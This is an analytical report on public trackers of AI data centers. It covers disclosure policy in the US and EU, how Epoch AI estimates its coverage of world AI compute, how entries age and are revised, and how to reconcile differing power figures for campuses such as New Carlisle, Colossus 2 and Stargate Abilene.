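People who want more disclosure want it for different reasons. Senators Warren and Hawley are mainly concerned with electricity bills. According to a letter from Warren's office, seven technology companies pledged in March 2026 to supply or pay for the power their data centers need, and the senators argue that only mandatory annual reporting can show whether the companies keep this promise.

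Maksimov emphasizes grid reliability. In Virginia, a voltage fluctuation once caused 60 data centers to disconnect and switch to their own generators. The sudden surplus of electricity forced grid operators to cut power plant output quickly to prevent wider outages. Better data on how data centers behave would help planners prepare for such events.

Residents usually want to know about a single site. *Data Centers and Community Priorities* (2026), from LCSSP, a science policy center at Caltech, describes their requests for information as a predictable response to a large industrial facility nearby.

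These groups don't all need public data. A grid operator can use confidential reports, and Maksimov suggests that EIA could anonymize and aggregate its data before releasing it. That would satisfy planners and improve national statistics, but it would not help a resident or outside researcher check a tracker's figure for one campus.

The commercial objection comes mainly from the companies that own and operate data centers. Schmidt and Joyner traced the EU's confidentiality rule to early 2024, when Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed identical text. The Commission's first draft already provided for publishing the data in aggregated form. The proposed text went further by classifying all information about individual sites as commercially sensitive, which would also shield it from freedom of information requests. The final regulation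 included that text almost word for word.

Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it supports greater transparency while protecting confidential business information. The Commission said confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Sources close to the matter say the Commission internally believes that operators might stop reporting if each site's data became public. This is a reasonable worry, but most operators haven't reported so far even with confidentiality. Enforcing the existing obligation might improve compliance more than promising confidentiality has.

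Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the rule could violate EU transparency law, and several pointed to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, argued that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. In May, thirty-five members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The campaign group AlgorithmWatch also objected in *Copy, paste, govern*.

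Irion's approach seems sensible because some data are much more sensitive than others. Detailed power data could show a competitor how quickly a company is installing chips, or that a colocation building is half empty, while last year's water use would reveal much less.

Some companies also object to the burden of reporting. EIA began a survey of cryptocurrency miners in 2024 under emergency powers, but stopped after two mining companies sued and called it rushed and invasive, according to Reuters reporter Kearney. The new survey has pilots and a comment period, so it is harder to call rushed.

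Governments and utilities often oppose publishing details of critical infrastructure because they could help someone plan an attack. EU rules reflect this concern by exempting operators of data centers that exclusively serve defense and civil protection from all reporting. For other sites, the confidentiality clause refers to commercial interests, not security. Satellite images already show where large data centers are and how many generators they have outside. The security argument is therefore stronger for hidden details, such as network connections and the layout of backup power, than for a site's annual electricity use.

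## Estimating how much of the total a tracker covers

There is no complete register of data centers, so a tracker's coverage has to be estimated by dividing the amount it lists by some total. The result can vary greatly depending on which total is used. On November 30, 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 sites, which is less than 1% of the 13,525 listings in the directory Data Center Map. But Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing power.

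Both percentages can be right because a few very large sites hold much of the computing power. According to Epoch AI's June 2026 data, the five largest sites had about 2.1 million H100e on March 31, roughly a tenth of the world total.

### How Epoch AI calculates its share

Epoch AI divides one estimate by another:

Coverage = H100e operating at listed sites ÷ H100e deployed worldwide

Only operating capacity counts toward the numerator of the coverage estimate. On November 18, 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which reuses Epoch AI's data, showed 76 of the 96 sites as operating. The other 20 were under construction, so they did not count toward coverage.

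The total comes from a separate database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits the company's AI hardware revenue among chip models using comments from earnings reports, then divides each model's share by its average price. For example, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had earned $100 billion from its Hopper chips outside China. At $25,000 each, that is 4 million chips. Google's figure comes from its payments to Broadcom, which helps produce its TPUs, while Amazon's relies mainly on a company disclosure and Huawei's on analysts' estimates. Epoch AI converts all the chips to H100e, so a million of Google's TPU v7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100e.

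When the data center database opened in November 2025, Epoch AI compared 2.5 million H100e at 13 sites with roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. It gave the share as about 15%, although 2.5 ÷ 15 is closer to 17%. The difference isn't important because both inputs are rounded.

Epoch AI's coverage estimate for March 31, 2026 is 26%, or 5.2 million divided by 20.2 million. The 20.2 million covers chips sold through the end of 2025, on the assumption that a chip takes three months to go into operation. As a rough check on the 5.2 million, adding the latest figure as of March 31 for each of the 56 sites in the underlying data gives about 4.9 million. The data also include an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities" that repeats the figures for Google Omaha, so including it in a total would count that site twice.

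The three-month assumption matters a lot because chip sales are growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, world computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, or about 27% per quarter. At that rate, if chips went into operation immediately, the March total would be about 26 million and coverage would be 20%. If they took six months, the total would be about 16 million and coverage would be 33%.

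### Why the interval is wide and lopsided

The estimated coverage for December 3, 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Some of that uncertainty comes from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, most of which have intervals spanning a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips.

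The Nvidia model's shipment estimates were fairly close to the company's own figures. Its estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs shipped through October 2025 was about 15% below the 3 million Nvidia disclosed, and its estimate of 4.3 million Hoppers was slightly above the disclosed 4 million. Each Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100e, so correcting both numbers would add around 0.9 million H100e to the world total and lower coverage in March from 26% to 25%.

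The site estimates add more uncertainty. If their errors were independent, many would cancel out across dozens of sites, but some assumptions affect many sites at once. For example, if Epoch AI is wrong about which chips Google installed in a given quarter, its estimates for several Google sites will be wrong in the same direction.

The interval is lopsided mainly because coverage is a ratio. If the world total is 1.5 times Epoch AI's estimate, coverage would be 46 ÷ 1.5 = 31%. If Epoch AI's estimate is 1.5 times too high, coverage would be 46 × 1.5 = 69%. The same error therefore lowers coverage by 15 percentage points or raises it by 23, depending on its direction. Epoch AI's interval extends a little further upward than this example, and other parts of its model may explain the difference.

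The chip database also has some known gaps, which push coverage in different directions:

| How Epoch AI counts the world total | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|
| Includes delivered chips, even if installation takes longer than expected | Makes it too low |
| Doesn't subtract retired chips | Makes it too low |
| Leaves out smaller chip designers | Makes it too high |
| Starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for others | Makes it too high |

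Epoch AI expects retirements to have only a small effect, since most of the world's AI computing power is recent. It also says the designers it covers account for the large majority of capacity.

Epoch AI used its chip-sales estimate to get the 46%, so dividing the capacity at listed sites by 46% to estimate the world total just gives the chip-sales estimate back. The result is also imprecise. Dividing by 46% multiplies the listed capacity by 2.2, but the interval allows anything from 1.3 to 3.3.

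### Why coverage changes

| Date | Sites listed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2025 | 13 | About 17% |
| March 31, 2026 | 56 in the June data | 26% |
| July 2026 | More than 60 | About 27% |
| September 16, 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | 99 on November 30 | 46% |

The July figure comes from *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), and the September figure comes from Epoch AI. The series changes when Epoch AI adds sites, when companies switch on buildings at sites it already lists, and when the world total grows.

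Growth in the world total lowers a tracker's coverage. If Epoch AI had still listed only 2.5 million H100e in March 2026, its share would have fallen to 12%. It needed to add another 0.9 million to stay at 17%.

New buildings increase coverage, but even a large one adds little. On November 1, 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Stargate Abilene from 764,000 to 1,019,000 H100e as the last two buildings came online, which added less than one percentage point of coverage.

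A tracker's coverage rises when it adds a site that was already running, even if no new computing capacity has come online. This explains much of the increase between the first two dates. In the June data, the same 56 sites had about 3.1 million H100e on November 4, 2025 and 4.9 million on March 31, 2026, or 21% and 24% of Epoch AI's world totals for those dates. With a fixed list, coverage rose by three or four points, compared with nine in the published figures. Most of the difference came from changes to the list and to the estimates for individual sites.

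The jump in coverage from 27% in July to 44% in September also seems to reflect better research more than faster construction. If the world total kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, listed capacity had to almost double in about two months. Companies don't switch on data centers that fast, so most of the increase was probably existing capacity that Epoch AI had just added to its list.

By contrast, the small rise from 44% to 46% required the tracker to add a lot of capacity. The world total would have grown by about 22% between mid-September and early December, enough to reduce coverage to 36% if tracked capacity had stayed the same.

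Epoch AI's update log has separate headings for new sites, construction progress and revisions, which helps readers see why a figure changed. However, the headings aren't always reliable. On October 28, the log listed an increase at Abilene from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e as a revision, although it reflected two more buildings that Oracle had already delivered.

### Other meanings of coverage

Other publishers use the word for quite different fractions, so their percentages can't be ranked against Epoch AI's:

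| Figure | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 46% | Operating computing capacity at listed sites | Estimated world AI computing capacity |
| SynMax, over 80% | Data centers it covers for 2025 to 2027 | Not stated in the announcement's text |
| EU database, 36% | Data centers that reported | Data centers required to report |
| Data Center Map, 37% | Listings with a power figure | All its own listings |

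SynMax announced its figure in 2025, after adding 1.3 GW of projects. The period suggests that the total is planned capacity, and the example projects are all in the United States, but the text doesn't define the total or its geographic scope. If SynMax compared itself with the list kept by its partner IIR Energy, projects that neither firm had found would be missing from both SynMax's count and the total. SynMax could then cover 80% of known projects but a much smaller share of what companies will build.

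A total based on plans can also be too high, because many announced projects will never open. A tracker that left them out would appear to have poor coverage even if it listed every project that will open. The total also changes whenever developers announce or cancel projects, so a figure for 2027 that was correct in 2025 may be wrong now.

Errors in the numerator can distort the estimate just as much. Voronoi, a data graphics site, used Epoch AI data to report that ten countries "collectively operate" clusters with 79 million H100e. That is almost four times the 20.2 million sold worldwide through 2025. Even another year of 2.6-fold growth would bring the total to only about 53 million. The graphic probably counted planned clusters as already running.

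Liang seems to have mixed two measures of the capacity in Epoch AI's database. The article says the sites in the database have about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of deployed AI compute. Dividing 12 million by 27% would give a world total of about 44 million H100e in July 2026, more than twice the total at the end of 2025. But the 12 million includes sites under construction, while Epoch AI's percentage counts only operating capacity.

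### What a selective sample can support

Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, so its database is a biased sample of AI data centers, but the bias is a problem only for some questions.

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months. It included only sites that had been the largest at some point since August 2024. This left ten observations, from 80,000 H100e at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus campus in May 2026. Epoch AI fitted a line to the logarithms of these values, which gave growth of 3.3 times a year.

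A missing site affects this result only if it was the largest in the world when it opened or expanded. If Epoch AI had missed 20 sites with 100,000 H100e each in March 2026, including them would have raised coverage from 26% to 36%, but Amazon's New Carlisle campus, with 690,000 H100e, would still have been the largest. Epoch AI could therefore measure the growth of the record reasonably well while covering only a quarter of the total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an older Epoch AI paper, found that the leading system's performance doubled every nine months, using a dataset that it estimated contained 10 to 20% of existing capacity.

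The growth rate is still quite uncertain. Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations that randomly varied each site's capacity and opening date to reflect possible errors. It assumed an 80% chance that a capacity estimate was within a factor of 1.3 of the truth for record holders, and within a factor of 1.5 for other sites. In the middle 90% of results, growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, which means doubling every ten months at the low end and every five months at the high end. Epoch AI calls this an illustrative range, not a true confidence interval. It also thinks the data is probably missing at least one record holder, perhaps a large facility outside the United States.

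Later data fit the trend well, but with so few points, one update can make the trend look either exactly right or too steep. Extending the line to November 30, 2026 gives about 1.45 million H100e. Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1.475 million on that date, but three days earlier had listed it at 1.112 million, well below the line.

The record also depends on what counts as one site. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, the two largest sites in SemiAnalysis's data are Google clusters around Omaha and Columbus, each with multiple campuses. Epoch AI lists Google's Columbus and New Albany sites separately. Together they had about 350,000 H100e in October 2025, just below the record of 370,000 at the time. Counting more Google campuses as part of the same site could have changed the record holder.

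Using the largest site's growth to estimate growth across the whole industry would now give too high a figure, although the two rates once appeared to match. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total capacity had also grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. More recently, Epoch AI researcher Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

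Averages are also unreliable. Dividing the database's 15.7 GW of IT power by its 99 sites gives 159 MW per site, but that average mainly reflects Epoch AI's size threshold and its inclusion of sites that haven't opened yet.

Comparing companies or countries requires similar coverage of each, which Epoch AI's databases don't provide. The older GPU Clusters database's coverage was 43% for Meta and less than 4% for Google's TPUs. At those rates, if each company had 1 million H100e, the database would list 430,000 for Meta and fewer than 40,000 for Google, making Meta look more than ten times as large. Dividing each company's listed capacity by its coverage would correct this in principle, but when coverage is below 4%, a small error in that percentage would change the result a lot.

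The same problem affects national shares in the newer database. Epoch AI uses a lower size threshold outside the United States, which adds foreign sites but doesn't ensure that the database covers the same share of each country's capacity. Only three of the 86 sites in September were in China, which could mean that China has few large AI data centers, that they are harder to find from public sources, or both.

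Chip sales are a better starting point for estimating each company's share. Epoch AI's ownership dataset uses Nvidia's statements about how much of its revenue comes from hyperscalers, so missing some of a hyperscaler's buildings doesn't lower its share of Nvidia chips in that dataset.

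## Checking how old an entry is and what has been revised

A tracker's figure for a site is only as recent as the evidence behind it, which can be months older than the tracker's latest update. Before using a figure, it helps to know how often the tracker is updated, when someone last looked at the site, and whether the number is an observation or a forecast.

### Update schedules

| Tracker | When new data appear | Version to write down |
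|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | No fixed schedule; its log has changes on eight days from October 19 to November 6, 2026 | Day of download |
| SemiAnalysis | Every quarter, with notes to clients in between | Quarterly release |
| Cleanview | Every day, through its data feed | Day of download |
| Aterio | Every day | Day of download |
| SynMax | Every week, for progress scores and research notes | Week |
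| 451 Research | Every quarter, for capacity use and revenue | Quarter and day of download |
| Analysys Mason | In dated editions, such as 2Q 2026 | Edition |
| EU database, proposed US survey | Every year | Reporting year |

Research firms also publish counts in articles that may stay online long after the numbers have changed. An article by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, lists 23.1 GW of data center capacity under construction at 831 sites worldwide, but its construction chart ends in 2025.

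### Updates without new observations

A tracker can be updated often without each site being checked often. Epoch AI's *Meta Temple* (2026), the entry for a Meta campus in Texas, has an update date of September 30, 2026 and lists 178 MW of IT power. Its latest satellite image is from February 24, when the third building was only an outline on the ground. The entry includes that building as operating because the completion date given in a regulatory filing has passed. Without the third building, the site would have 152 MW.

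Dates in filings can be too early or too late. The filing for the first two buildings at Temple gave a planned completion date of March 1, 2026, but Epoch AI thinks they were operating by December 9, 2025.

Amazon's New Carlisle campus is a larger example. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), the site had 910 MW of IT power in the latest image, from June 3. The current figure of 1,037 MW includes two buildings that nobody has reported seeing in operation. Epoch AI assumed that their roofs were finished in late January, then added its usual five months between a finished roof and operation, and four more because some equipment was still missing. The result is late October, close to the entry's date of October 19.

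The Epoch AI log lists the increase under "Buildout progress", although the entry cites no observation after June. For both Temple and New Carlisle, the update date is the same as the forecast date. This suggests that the date changed because the forecast date had arrived, not because anyone had made a new observation.

The 1,037 MW figure may still be right. In June 2025, Epoch AI used the same rule to count the first seven buildings at New Carlisle as operating. Four months later, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running there, which is consistent with seven operating buildings.

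### How to check one entry

1. Find the as-of date. In Epoch AI's download, this is the "Date" column of the Timelines table. On a site's page, it is the date beside each step of the buildout, not the "Updated" date at the top.
2. Find the date of the latest image. If the as-of date is later, look for other evidence from after the image, such as drone video or a company statement.
3. Decide whether the row is an observation or a forecast. The Epoch AI table has no column for this, so the reader has to use the construction notes. Phrases like "looks complete" describe an image, while "estimate", "rule of thumb" and "stated completion date" usually mean a forecast.
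4. Search for later events, especially company statements, new permits and local news.

Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio shows why the third step matters. The latest observation in Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) is from August 31, when the site had 471 MW. The evidence is good, because infrared drone video showed heat from the roof vents of four of the six tents beside a gas plant, and the plant was running at about 69% of its capacity, which is what four of the six tents would need.

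The next row for Prometheus was a forecast of 676 MW for November 30. It relied on documents with phrases like "late 2026" and on drone footage of a second gas plant whose turbines were installed but not yet running. On November 27, the database still used 471 MW for Prometheus, which was not among the five largest sites. In the Epoch AI copy of November 30, it ranked fourth, at the forecast 676 MW. The database total grew by about 0.6 GW in those three days, and a third of that growth came from this forecast.

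The notes can also reveal mistakes. The 2028 forecast for New Carlisle starts from foundations visible in May 2026, but the row for June 3 describes the same land as bare. If the June description is right, construction started later than the forecast assumes, and the 2028 date is probably too early.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis illustrates the fourth step. Until at least November 27, the database listed it at 946 MW, a figure from June. Winer (2026), in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, reports that the newer figure of 1,246 MW comes from an image taken on October 28. Colossus 2 had therefore already overtaken New Carlisle when Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first on November 6.

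On December 6, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that Colossus 2 would reach about double the 1,246 MW within about 30 days. That is roughly 2.5 GW, far above the 1,776 MW Epoch AI projects for early 2027. Winer notes that Musk didn't list the buildings that would come online. The post is a good reason to check the entry again in January, but it isn't evidence that the capacity exists.

Later events can also change who will use a site. Epoch AI mentions that OpenAI pulled out of the planned expansion at Abilene, so older forecasts of OpenAI's capacity may include power that will go to another company.

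### Adding up a downloaded table

Epoch AI's Timelines table contains both past and future rows. For many sites, the last row describes the finished campus years from now, so keeping only the last row for each site does not reliably give current values.

Globaia (2026) has a copy of the data from September 4, 2026, when there were 86 sites. It gives very different totals depending on which rows a reader uses:

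| Rows included | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Latest row up to September 4 for each site | 13,257 MW | 13.9 million H100e |
| Last row for each site | 35,676 MW | 64.0 million H100e |

The careless total is 2.7 times too high for power and 4.6 times too high for computing capacity. The error in computing capacity is larger because many of the planned buildings are due to get newer chips.

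Adding every row is even worse. The Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, had no operating buildings in September, and so no computing power. Its ten forecast rows give running totals, from 140 MW for the first building to 1,400 MW for all ten, so adding them gives 7,700 MW.

The safe order is to delete every row dated after the day of interest, keep the latest remaining row for each site, and then check which of those rows are forecasts whose dates have arrived. The database's "current" columns reflect the first two steps but not the third.

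Websites that reuse Epoch AI's data can make estimates look verified. Globaia describes everything before the present day on its chart as verified. Its file gives August 9, 2026 as the latest verification date for a data center in Melbourne, but the last image was from May, and Epoch AI had allowed three more months for the building to open. Globaia also draws straight lines between dated rows, so its file gives a CoreWeave site in Norway about 24 MW in December 2024, more than seven months before Epoch AI first counts the building as operating.

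### Revisions that affect every site

A tracker's figures can change even when nothing has changed at the data centers. If the compilers revise a model or a unit, many entries change at once.

Epoch AI used a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt at launch in November 2025 and now uses $38 billion, but almost all of this 14% drop comes from a change of unit. The launch announcement gave the cost per gigawatt of server power, which covers only the AI servers. The current figure is per gigawatt of IT power, which is 1.14 times as large as server power, and dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion. Both versions put the cost at around $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

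The entry for Colossus 2 uses the same conversion. SpaceX told investors that its first cluster there had about 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) interprets as server power. Multiplying by 1.14 gives the 239 MW of IT power in the entry.

The headline power figure has also changed, from facility power in the launch announcement to IT power on the current site pages. Someone who compares an old figure with a new one could mistakenly think that a site had shrunk by a sixth or more.

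Changes to chip assumptions usually affect a smaller group of sites. When Epoch AI revised the chips at Huawei's Wuhu site in November, it also cut the forecast for the company's Horinger site from 168,000 to 141,000 H100e.

The best way to spot a revised cost model is to compare two saved copies of the database. If the cost of every site has changed by the same percentage while power has stayed the same, the compilers have probably changed the cost model. If only one site has changed, the reason should be in its notes.

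### Revisions that affect one site

At launch, Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026. On November 27, 2026, its database listed 1.112 million, about a fifth less. Three days later it listed 1.475 million, slightly more than the forecast. The new estimate relied on an image from October, so the forecast had already come true when the November 27 figure made it look too optimistic.

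In August, Epoch AI expected the third building at Colossus 2 to be complete in late February 2027, but it counted the building as already operating in the October image.

Forecasts for unfinished sites can change several times in a few months. In the September copy, Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana was due to have 1,676 MW of IT power at the start of 2028. The Epoch AI ranking of November 6 gave 1,632 MW. By November 27, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projected 2,064 MW in the last quarter of 2029. An undated citation of "Epoch AI's forecast for Hyperion" could refer to any of these.

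A new guess about the owner can also change a forecast. On October 30, Epoch AI named Meta as the speculative owner of the chips planned for a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. It also changed its forecast for the site, replacing some of the Rubin chips with older B300s. Projected computing capacity fell from 3.67 to 2.25 million H100e, and the log shows no change in power.

Revisions can also change the figures for past dates. Epoch AI's table of record holders, which labels its rows "Observed frontier", listed Prometheus at 760,000 H100e in May 2026. The later entry for Prometheus gives 419,000 for May 18, because the tents were not yet operating. That would put it well behind New Carlisle, which had 686,000 at the time.

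### The launch forecasts of gigawatt sites

In November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026. The table below compares those forecasts with the latest entries. The entries give IT power, so the dates for facility power assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 1.4 for Abilene, and 1.35 for Colossus 2. The Colossus 2 ratio is implied by its latest figures.

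| Site | Launch forecast for 1 GW of facility power | Latest date for 1 GW of facility power | Latest date for 1 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Microsoft Fayetteville, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Not reached; about 763 MW | Not reached; 636 MW |
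| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | July 2027 (forecast) | July 2028 (forecast) |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | Never; 824 MW when complete |

All five forecasts were too early. Three of the sites were two to four months late, while Prometheus is more than a year behind. Some of the apparent delay at Prometheus arose because Epoch AI removed several buildings from the entry in April. The date also depends on the assumed peak PUE. At a PUE of 1.4, Prometheus would pass 1 GW of facility power in January 2027.

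The dates are less exact than they look. Colossus 2 has one row for April 6 and another for June 15, and it could have passed 1 GW on any day between those dates. New Carlisle's October date and Abilene's November date are forecasts, though both dates are now in the past.

Checking the original forecasts against the database's IT power column would make Abilene look like a failure when it was just late, because only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are above 1,000 MW in that column.

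### Saving and citing a dated copy

Epoch AI's *Overview* (2026) suggests a citation that includes the date of access. The date is necessary, but it doesn't let a later reader recover the cited numbers, because the link leads to the current file, where they will have changed. The page also provides a line of Python that loads the data from the same address, so rerunning an old analysis can give different results.

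It is safer to download the complete ZIP package and put the date in the file name. The table of sites doesn't include the dated rows, which are in a separate table. For an important figure, it also helps to save the site's page and calculation sheet. Under Epoch AI's open license, an author can post the exact copy of the data alongside an article.

Paid data usually come with more restrictions, so it is worth checking the contract before sharing a file. A citation of the SemiAnalysis model should name the quarterly release and any later note that changed the figure. Cleanview lets users download a filtered table, and the citation should list the filters so that another reader can get the same total.

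A useful citation gives the unit, the date the figure applies to, the type of evidence and the date of the database copy. A citation for Colossus 2 could read "Colossus 2, 1,246 MW of IT power, estimated from an image of October 28, 2026; Epoch AI, AI data centers, copy of November 30, 2026." The Prometheus figure in the same copy is a forecast, so its citation should also give the last observed value: "676 MW of IT power, forecast for November 30, 2026; last observed at 471 MW on August 31."

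## Explaining different figures for the same campus

In late November 2026, Epoch AI and Cleanview gave very different sizes for the same three campuses:

| Campus | Epoch AI, IT power on November 27 | Cleanview, capacity on November 23 | Cleanview's figure divided by Epoch AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 2,202 MW | 2.1 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 2,844 MW | 3.0 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,200 MW | 1.5 |

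For New Carlisle and Abilene, the gap almost disappears once both figures describe the same thing. It helps to make the adjustments in a fixed order:

1. Convert IT power to facility power.
2. Separate operating buildings from planned ones.
3. Compare the boundaries of the site.
4. Treat whatever is left as a possible disagreement.

Units come first because the later steps compare power per building, which only works if both trackers mean the same kind of power.

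### Converting to the same unit

In its documentation, Cleanview defines capacity only as "power capacity in megawatts" and warns that the number may be an estimate based on public announcements. It almost certainly means facility power, because Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* lists Building 1 at 150 MW, close to the 144 MW of facility power calculated from Oracle's delivery figures.

Multiplying the IT power of the whole campus by Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4 gives 1,154 MW for Abilene, and Cleanview's 1,200 MW is only 4% higher. Large gaps remain for the other two campuses. New Carlisle comes to 1,244 MW at the PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers, and Colossus 2 comes to 1,324 MW at 1.4. Epoch AI's latest figures for Colossus 2 imply a PUE of 1.35, which would give 1,277 MW. Both results for Colossus 2 are less than half of the 2,844 MW listed for it.

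The unit can also vary within one tracker. Cleanview's *Stargate* entry, also for Abilene, lists a capacity of 200 MW for the first phase. The phase's floor area of 980,000 square feet is exactly twice that of Building 1, so the entry covers the first two buildings, which would have 300 MW according to the building entries. The 200 MW figure is close to the two buildings' IT power of 206 MW. Someone who mistook it for facility power and divided by 1.4 to estimate IT power would get 143 MW, about 30% too low.

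### Separating operating from planned buildings

Cleanview's *AWS New Carlisle* lists 69 MW each for Building 1, which is operating, and Building 22, which it expects in 2027. Epoch AI's plan for the campus has 32 buildings. At 69 MW each, they would total 2,208 MW, so Cleanview's total of 2,202 MW must include the buildings Amazon hasn't finished.

Epoch AI counts 18 of the 32 buildings as operating. A proportional share of Cleanview's total for 18 buildings is 1,239 MW, close to the 1,244 MW calculated from Epoch AI's figure. This match shows that the trackers agree about the power of a typical building. It doesn't show that 18 are running, because the figures for 16 buildings, 1,101 and 1,092 MW, match almost as well.

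The 69 MW may also be an average rather than the power of any particular building. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that the campus would ultimately draw 2.2 GW, which is 69 MW per building if divided equally among 32 buildings. Epoch AI instead estimates about 57 MW of IT power for each of the first 16 buildings and 63 MW for each of the rest.

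Epoch AI projects 1,925 MW of IT power, or 2,310 MW of facility power, for the finished campus, 5% above Cleanview's total of 2.2 GW. This agreement is stronger evidence because Epoch AI based the power of the 14 planned buildings on an air permit from May 2026, six months after the 2.2 GW figure appeared in the press, rather than just dividing that figure among the buildings.

Older Cleanview entries for New Carlisle divide the campus into a 525 MW Phase 1 and a 1,725 MW expansion. The total of 2,250 MW matches the 30 buildings then planned at 75 MW each. Adding these phases to the newer building entries would give New Carlisle about 4,450 MW, twice its planned size.

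The trackers' figures for Abilene agree partly because of when they are compared. Cleanview gives the total planned capacity as 1.2 GW, and Epoch AI has counted all eight buildings as operating since November 1. At the start of September, Epoch AI's timeline showed only four buildings operating, with 412 MW of IT power or 577 MW of facility power. Cleanview's figure would then have been about twice Epoch AI's facility power figure, even though the trackers agreed about the finished campus.

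Epoch AI also expects Colossus 2 to grow. Its ranking of November 6 projected 1,531 MW of IT power in 2027, and it has since raised this to 1,776 MW. The table compares the finished campuses, using that newer projection:

| Campus | Operating facility power, from Epoch AI | Planned facility power, from Epoch AI | Cleanview's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,244 MW | 2,310 MW | 2,202 MW |
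| Colossus 2 | 1,324 MW | 2,486 MW | 2,844 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,154 MW | 1,154 MW | 1,200 MW |

The remaining gap at Colossus 2 is 358 MW, or 446 MW at a peak PUE of 1.35.

### Comparing site boundaries

Colossus 2 has spread across several properties on both sides of the Tennessee-Mississippi border. Baxtel's directory page *xAI* covers MACROHARDRR, a former warehouse in Southaven, Mississippi, and lists four other buildings of the complex within about a mile: Macrohard, Minihard, Spam and Gun Range. All five fit Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb for a single site. Colossus 1 is 8.4 miles (13.6 km) from the warehouse, and Epoch AI lists it in a separate entry, *Colossus 1*, with 340 MW of IT power.

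In May 2026, Cleanview had a separate entry, *Colossus 3*, for a planned 160 MW building in DeSoto County, Mississippi. Its listed floor area of 810,000 square feet matches the figure for MACROHARDRR in Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, so the two names refer to the same building. According to Baxtel, SpaceX's prospectus includes this building in the Colossus 2 cluster. Epoch AI takes its chip numbers for Colossus 2 from SpaceX's filing, so its entry probably includes the building too. If so, adding "Colossus 3" to Epoch AI's figure would count the building twice.

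Official announcements can also make it harder to distinguish a site's capacity from the company's total. The Mississippi Governor's Office, in *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026), wrote that the Southaven data center would "increase the company's computing power to nearly 2 gigawatts." That figure is the company's total, but someone compiling a tracker could easily record it as the capacity of the Southaven data center.

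None of the gap at Abilene comes from where the trackers draw the campus boundary, because both Stargate figures exclude the neighboring Microsoft site. Epoch AI lists that site separately as *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, with a planned IT power of 672 MW, and Cleanview's 1,200 MW equals eight buildings of 150 MW each. The Microsoft site began as an expansion of Stargate, so another tracker might treat the two as one campus and list about 1,500 MW of planned IT power.

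### What remains unexplained at Colossus 2

In August 2026, Cleanview listed Colossus 2 as a single operating building of 1,563 MW, 18% above the 1,324 MW calculated from Epoch AI's figure at the time. Cleanview's profile of the site put the chip count at roughly 550,000 GPUs, while Epoch AI added up three stages from SpaceX's filing to get at least 440,000. Cleanview's count is 25% above that minimum, so the difference in chip counts could account for the whole gap in power.

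Cleanview's figure may have been premature rather than wrong. Epoch AI's estimate after the October satellite image, 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, corresponds to about 584,000 GPUs. But Colossus 2 had no utility power in May, when Cleanview counted 59 gas turbines with a combined capacity of about 1.3 GW. Supplying 1,563 MW would have required 20% more capacity than those turbines had.

Between August and November 23, Cleanview's figure rose by 1,281 MW to 2,844 MW. Earlier in November, Baxtel reported that Gun Range and Spam would together house about 420,000 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. SpaceX's filing gives 220 MW of server power for 110,000 GB300s, or 2,000 watts each. At that rate, the new buildings would need 840 MW for servers, 958 MW of IT power and, at a peak PUE of 1.35, 1,293 MW of facility power. Adding this to Cleanview's August figure gives 2,856 MW, which is within 1% of its November figure.

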